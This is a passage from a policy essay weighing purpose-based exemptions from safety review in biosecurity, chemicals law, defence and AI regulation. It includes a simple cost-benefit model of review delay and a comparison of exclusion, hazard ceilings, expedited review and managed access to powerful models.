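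Governments tried to fix this in the 1990s. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention*, a negotiating draft, has sections on compliance measures, declarations and quantity thresholds, some of them in square brackets because negotiators had not agreed on the wording. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the protocol. US officials argued that inspections would not catch determined cheats and could expose defence and commercial secrets.

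The first objection has some force, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a small stock before inspectors arrive. But tonnes of anthrax are much harder to hide than a vial. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a similar purpose test, does provide for inspections. Its inspectors have confirmed the destruction of every chemical stockpile that member states declared, although Syria hid part of its programme from them. Inspections can't rule out cheating, but they make it harder and more expensive.

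The most important factor in each field was whether an outsider could check the claimed purpose. Japan had to stop JARPA II because it could not justify its catch targets to judges outside its government, but those judges could protect whales only while Japan accepted their authority. The one-tonne cap in REACH is practical because inspectors can measure a quantity more easily than a motive. The Biological Weapons Convention had the most adaptable rule but failed to stop the Soviet programme because nobody had the power to verify what the laboratories were making.

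## Arguments for and against purpose-based exemptions

A system's purpose may be a poor reason to exempt it from review, even when outsiders can check that purpose. Most arguments for exemptions come from people who work in the fields concerned, including biologists, AI researchers and defence specialists. Several would accept less than a full exemption.

### Arguments for exemptions

Research usually exposes fewer people than commercial use does, so the same flaw does less harm. EBRC's *Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight of Dual Use Research* (2023), a response to a White House request for comments, gives an example from plant disease. Scientists add genes that help bacteria infect a crop, or remove genes that let the crop resist them, but they often work far from where the crop grows, so an escaped microbe would have few plants to infect. Similarly, a hiring program that ranks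 only invented applicants cannot keep anyone from getting a job.

But only some research has low exposure. If a laboratory creates a virus that spreads between people, an accident involving one technician could affect millions. Responding to the same White House request, Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues pointed out in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC* that the public has not consented to this risk and mostly does not know about it. AI research can spread too. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how datasets meant only for research end up in commercial products, sometimes deliberately. Lawmakers can deal with this by exempting research only while it stays contained, as EU chemicals law does.

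The argument from delay is that if a product works, people who need it suffer while they wait for reviewers to finish. The first benefit EBRC lists for keeping the vaccine exclusion in the US rules on dangerous pathogens is preventing delays to vaccines. EBRC adds that companies expecting slow or unpredictable reviews might move vaccine research and manufacturing abroad, leaving the US less prepared for an emergency.

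Even so, EBRC thinks it may be reasonable to drop the blanket exclusion if the government creates a fast review procedure at the same time, much as the federal biosecurity board proposed in 2023. Inglesby and colleagues argue that the speed of review depends heavily on how many staff the government assigns to it. Scientists had reportedly waited a long time even to learn that their projects didn't need review. Officials could also approve a well-understood step once, such as making high-growth vaccine strains, and use that decision as a precedent. Fast review is a good replacement for the exclusion if the government pays for enough reviewers. If it doesn't, excluding routine vaccine work might do less harm than a long queue.

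Wernick and Meding argue that universities also lack the money for industrial compliance. According to estimates cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Unlike a company, a small academic team that gives its model away cannot recover that money from customers. EBRC fears that institutions with too few reviewers would shut down whole areas of research.

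But a small start-up has the same problem, and a large university hospital may be able to afford compliance. Size and income are therefore better grounds for relief than a scientific purpose. Wernick and Meding propose giving researchers the same concessions as small companies, which fits this reasoning. They agree that scientific freedom should not outweigh threats to health or safety, but doubt that rules written for manufacturers are a good way to find those threats in research. Inglesby and colleagues suggest a central biosafety committee that institutions could use instead of building all the expertise themselves.

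Defence specialists argue that armed forces need secrecy and already have their own rules. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, Cheverton (2025) notes that the law of armed conflict, not domestic legislation, governs AI in military operations. She warns that a register of AI models could help an enemy even if it left out military systems, because it might list the commercial models inside them. Cheverton worked for the UK's Ministry of Defence for fifteen years, and the AI company Primer sponsored her paper.

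Secrecy is a reason to keep test results from the public, but not to skip the tests. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that American engineers developed formal limits on acceptable risk during the nuclear arms race. One of them, Chauncey Starr, proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet established safety standards too, and argue that weaker standards would leave the armed forces with systems that enemies can exploit. They rely more on history than on data about AI failures, but unreliable software is unlikely to give a military an advantage. Cheverton herself recommends that defence organisations adopt civilian risk-assessment tools and align their technical standards with civilian ones where possible, mainly to save money.

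AI companies make a different security argument, that defenders should get powerful tools before attackers do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this "differential access". If a developer withholds a model with strong hacking skills from everyone, the people who protect hospitals and schools can't use it, while a hostile state may steal it or build its own. The proposal is to give the most capable models only to defenders who can keep them secure and whose work matters most to others.

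Project Glasswing gives defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 initial partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The company then invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements first. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to biology. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving GPT-Rosalind to vetted groups, such as a company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

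The defenders' head start may be short, and access controls can fail. A handful of people in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks.

Attackers can also wait for a similar model that anyone can download. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Barry, writing for Epoch AI, later gave a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that, because of the progress of open models,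 the debate over restricting Mythos no longer matters.

That claim goes too far, because defenders can repair a lot of software in six months. But the repairs must also reach users quickly. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a downloadable model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Anthropic itself says that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and fixing flaws, not finding them. In any case, the argument supports giving defenders early access to a model, not exempting the model from safety tests.

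### Arguments against exemptions

Inglesby and colleagues argue that a project's risk to the public depends on the organism it is likely to produce, not on the project's label or funder. A virus made to help develop a vaccine is as contagious as the same virus made for any other purpose. By the same reasoning, the hazard of an AI model depends on what it can do and who can use it.

However, a rule based only on capability could cover far too many useful tools. EBRC notes that someone might be able to use AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's protein model, to design a more heat-resistant botulinum toxin. Reviewing every federally funded protein-design tool for that reason would waste reviewers' time. Purpose can help them decide what to examine first, especially when considered with a particular method. Inglesby and colleagues would presume that scientists who adapt a virus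 to mice to test drugs or vaccines do not need the special review. The presumption would not apply if the scientists deliberately selected for airborne spread.

Purposes are also hard to verify, and they change. Inglesby and colleagues note that scientists often alter their plans during a project, usually for good reasons, and that it is hard to predict whether someone will misuse a model built for a harmless purpose. They want researchers to report new dangers at least once a year.

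One answer is to end the exemption when the purpose changes. The legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer, cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), think the EU's research exemption arguably ends once a developer releases a system to the public. This rule works for a public release, which anyone can see, but not for a change of purpose that only a company's employees know about.

Checking facts about the user is often easier than checking a motive. On *Request access*, the application page for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI asks each organisation for a process for reporting misconduct and a named person responsible for safety. Applicants must also show government identification. These checks give OpenAI someone to hold responsible, though they can't prove that a project is harmless.

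Exemptions also give firms a reason to relabel commercial work as research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives an older example of firms avoiding a rule. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified.

Courts can reject a false label. In American patent law, several defendants who used someone else's invention to make money claimed an exemption for experiments and lost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* acknowledges that there was little documented avoidance of the AI Act when the paper appeared in 2025. Abolishing purpose-based exemptions would not end relabelling. A company could market software for schools as a general-purpose model that teachers happen to find useful, to try to avoid the high-risk duties for education.

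Exaggerating a benefit is harder to detect than inventing a purpose. Inglesby and colleagues give the example of scientists who recreated the 1918 influenza virus and called the benefits "obvious and manifold". Inglesby and colleagues argue that every public health benefit the scientists claimed came from the virus's genetic sequence or from existing knowledge, so nobody had needed to recreate the live virus. The same exaggeration can mislead reviewers in an ordinary review, but they at least have a chance to ask about safer methods.

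Critics also object that exemptions can remove the most dangerous projects from review. Inglesby and colleagues worry that a project with only a distant connection to vaccines could escape review even if an accident might start a pandemic. An exemption for defence can cover software that helps choose targets.

The main counterargument is that dangerous fields often have their own strict reviews, such as the Pentagon's approval process for autonomous weapons. Civilian rules for general-purpose models can also affect the military tools that contractors build from them, which is why Cheverton calls the boundaries of defence exemptions "porous". She sees this as a possible drawback for defence, but it also means that some civilian safety work carries over to those tools. However, civilian testing of a language model would not show how well it identifies targets, so the safety of the exemption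 depends on the quality of the military review that replaces the civilian one.

Finally, exemptions may let a project's benefits count twice. A vaccine project might be exempt from government review because vaccines save lives, and a university committee might then accept a larger risk for the same reason. Inglesby and colleagues would consider the benefit only in the review of risks and benefits, and would count only what the project adds beyond what safer research could achieve with the same money.

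Supporters of exemptions can reply that a project's benefit matters both when deciding whether to delay it for a review and when deciding whether to approve it. That is correct, but less of the benefit counts against a delay than in favour of approval. Suppose a drug would save 10 lives a month for ten years, or 1,200 in total. All 1,200 count in favour of approving it, but only 30 count against a three-month review, because the drug can still save the rest afterwards.

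### When review is worth the delay

A simple formula makes this trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the chance that a project causes serious harm, *q* the share of the harm that review would prevent, and *H* the size of the harm. Review is worth its delay when

p × q × H > cost of delay.

Suppose the drug could cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and review would prevent half of the expected deaths. Then *H* is 10,000 and *q* is 0.5. If the drug would save 10 lives a month, a three-month delay would lead to 30 deaths, so review is worthwhile if *p* is above 30 ÷ 5,000, or 0.6%. If the drug would save 20 lives a month, the delay would lead to 60 deaths and the threshold would rise to 1.2%. A 1% chance of disaster would therefore justify review at 10 lives a month but not at 20.

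The government could also offer a faster, less thorough review. Suppose it takes one month and prevents 30% of the expected harm. The table shows the expected number of lives each review saves, minus the lives lost to delay.

| Chance of disaster | Full review, drug saves 10 a month | Fast review, drug saves 10 a month | Full review, drug saves 20 a month | Fast review, drug saves 20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
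| 0.3% | -15 | -1 | -45 | -11 |
| 0.5% | -5 | +5 | -35 | -5 |
| 1% | +20 | +20 | -10 | +10 |
| 2% | +70 | +50 | +40 | +40 |
| 3% | +120 | +80 | +90 | +70 |

The full review becomes better than the fast one when the chance of disaster, *p*, rises above 1% for the first drug and 2% for the more beneficial one. A good purpose can therefore justify a faster or lighter review, or no review when the risk is very low. But the right choice depends on *p*, and granting an exclusion means assuming that *p* is low without measuring it.

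Even if that assumption is true on average, relying on it can still cause a disaster. Imagine 100 projects to develop drugs like the first one, of which 99 are harmless and one has a 30% chance of killing 10,000 people. The average risk is 0.3%, below the threshold. Fully reviewing all 100 would cause 3,000 deaths through delay and prevent 1,500, so excluding them all from review would be better. But checking each project for three days would cause only about 100 deaths in total. If the check identified the dangerous project, fully reviewing it would cause another 30 deaths and prevent 1,500.

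The formula leaves out the cost of the review. If the money spent on staff and paperwork could have saved 20 lives elsewhere, the threshold for the first drug rises from 0.6% to 1%. Reviewers may also reject a good drug by mistake, which would do far more harm than a delay. But many drugs don't work. If only one in three such drugs works, the expected loss from a three-month delay falls to 10 lives and the threshold to 0.2%.

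People also disagree widely about *H*. If the worst accident would kill 1,000 people, review of the first drug is worthwhile only when *p* is above 6%. If it would kill a million, the threshold is 0.006%. Experts who agree on everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same project. The formula counts all deaths equally, whether the victim was a patient waiting for a drug or a stranger who never agreed to the risk. It also takes *p* as fixed, although developers may choose safer designs when they expect a review.

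### Four designs compared

Lawmakers and companies can respond to an AI system's beneficial purpose in at least four ways. The table shows which arguments each one at least partly addresses.

| Design | Arguments for exemptions it answers | Arguments against exemptions it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Low exposure, delay, compliance cost, secrecy | None | Nobody measures the hazard |
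| Exemption with a hazard ceiling | Low exposure, delay and cost for low-risk work | Hazard, high stakes | Someone must find out which projects exceed the ceiling |
| Expedited review | Delay | Hazard, high stakes, relabelling | It needs enough reviewers and still involves paperwork |
| Managed access | Defenders first | Hazard from open access, unverified purposes | Approved users can leak or misuse the model |

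A full exclusion takes the least work to administer and is the easiest to understand. It makes most sense where even the worst project could do little harm, because a wrong guess about *p* matters less there.

A *hazard ceiling* limits an exemption to work below a certain level of danger. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source general-purpose models, but not for those with systemic risk. EBRC suggests something similar for biology by exempting particular experiments instead of whole fields. Scientists could still collect and sequence viruses without special review, but not genetically modify the ones they find. They could test vaccines against existing pathogens, but might need further oversight to make high-growth strains.

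Under expedited review, reviewers assess projects with a beneficial purpose sooner but still examine their hazards. Companies have less reason to relabel their projects because a false claim gains them only a few weeks. Universities would still have to prepare the documents, so expedited review does little to reduce compliance costs unless the government also offers small institutions simpler forms or shared experts. It can work for secret projects if the reviewers have security clearances.

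Managed access mainly controls who can use a system, so it works best alongside a review of the system itself. It also becomes harder to control as it grows. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, estimated that thousands of people at the first 40 or so companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, making a leak almost inevitable. Yet Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced security tools. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends starting with defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. That keeps the group small, but a school or rural hospital has to rely on its suppliers to find and fix flaws in its software.

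The designs can also be combined. For an AI model that helps design vaccines, a capability test could show whether it exceeds a hazard ceiling. If it doesn't, the developer could release it without further review, after a delay of only a few days. If it does, reviewers could examine it within a month because of its medical value, and the developer could then give access only to laboratories with adequate security.
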